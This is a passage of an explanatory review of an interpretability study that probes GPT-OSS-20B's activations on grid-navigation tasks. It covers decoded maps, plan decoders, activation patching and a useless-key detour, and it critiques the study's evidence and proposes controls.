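| Grid size | Moves that are right on the true grid | Moves that are right on the decoded map | Mistakes that are right on the decoded map |
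|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes were good moves according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. KataGo's failure to save its surrounded group had a similar explanation. Such explanations are easy to invent because, as McGregor and colleagues' theorem implies, any move looks rational given some false belief. A decoded map is better than a guess because the researchers obtain it from the activations before checking whether it fits the move.

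But the decoded map also makes many correct moves look wrong. On 15 by 15 grids, about 21 of every 100 moves are mistakes, and about 13 of these would be correct if the decoded map were the true grid. But about 13 of the 79 correct moves would then be wrong, so overall the map fits the model's moves no better than the true grid does. On 7 by 7 grids, it makes about one mistake look correct and eight or nine correct moves look wrong. If the decoded map accurately recorded what the model acted on, it should fit the moves better than the true grid does.

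Arghal and colleagues think the problem may come from reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for each, the maps fitted the model's moves better than the true grid did. This is consistent with the model representing positions with uncertainty, but the evidence is weak because allowing more positions gives each move more chances to fit.

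Chance could also account for some of the 57.9 per cent. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so quite a few mistakes would fit a map with an arbitrary error. A useful control would be to shift the goal by the same distance in a random direction and count how many mistakes fit that map. If clearly more mistakes fit the decoded maps, the evidence that the agent has a mistaken belief would be much stronger.

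### Do the activations contain a plan?

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once so that it could not use its earlier predictions to guess later moves. The best version predicted the first move correctly in 41.5 per cent of cases before the model reasoned and in 66.5 per cent afterwards. Random guessing would be correct in 25 per cent of cases.

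The pattern reversed for sequences of five or more moves, which the decoder predicted better from activations recorded before the reasoning. Using these, it got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3 per cent of cases and the first seven in 3.8 per cent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a rough longer plan to a sharper choice of the next step.

Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a decoder using only the goal's rough location would do much better, because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. The evidence for a plan is therefore much weaker than in the Sokoban network, where researchers could read whole routes and change the agent's behaviour by altering them.

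### What the probes leave open

GPT-OSS-20B may not use the information that the probe recovers at the end of the prompt. It can reread the text of the grid while it reasons, so it may choose its move without relying on that blurred map. Some of the blur could also come from the probe, if the model stores the positions precisely in a form that the probe can't decode.

Arghal and colleagues tried to test this on 7 by 7 grids. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying activations at one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Copying them at all layers together did change it, but only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer.

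Changing every layer shows that the position of the agent or the goal affects the model's choice, which was already clear from its behaviour, but not that the model uses the map the probe decoded. The failures at single layers don't show that the map is unused either, since the same information may be spread across several layers. In the cheese-maze network, by contrast, changing one activation could send the agent somewhere else. To justify calling the decoded map a belief that guides the model, researchers would need to move the goal on that map without changing the grid's text, and see the model head for the new place.

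### The attraction of a useless key

The decoded maps also don't explain why the model sometimes collects a useless key. In a further test, the researchers offered two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. If the key had no effect on its choice, it should have taken that route about half the time, unless it preferred the route for some other reason. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key present and 75.5 per cent without it.

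Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. But the model's instructions explained how keys open doors, so it may have collected the key to open a door that it wrongly represented as blocking its way.

The researchers decoded maps only for grids without keys, so their results can't show whether the model detours to the key because it wrongly believes a door blocks its path or because the key itself attracts it. A probe trained to recognise doors could help. Suppose it found a nonexistent door on the decoded map. If an intervention that removed the door from the map made the model ignore the key, the detour was a reasonable step based on a false belief. If the model still went for the key when its map showed a clear path, the key itself would be attracting it.
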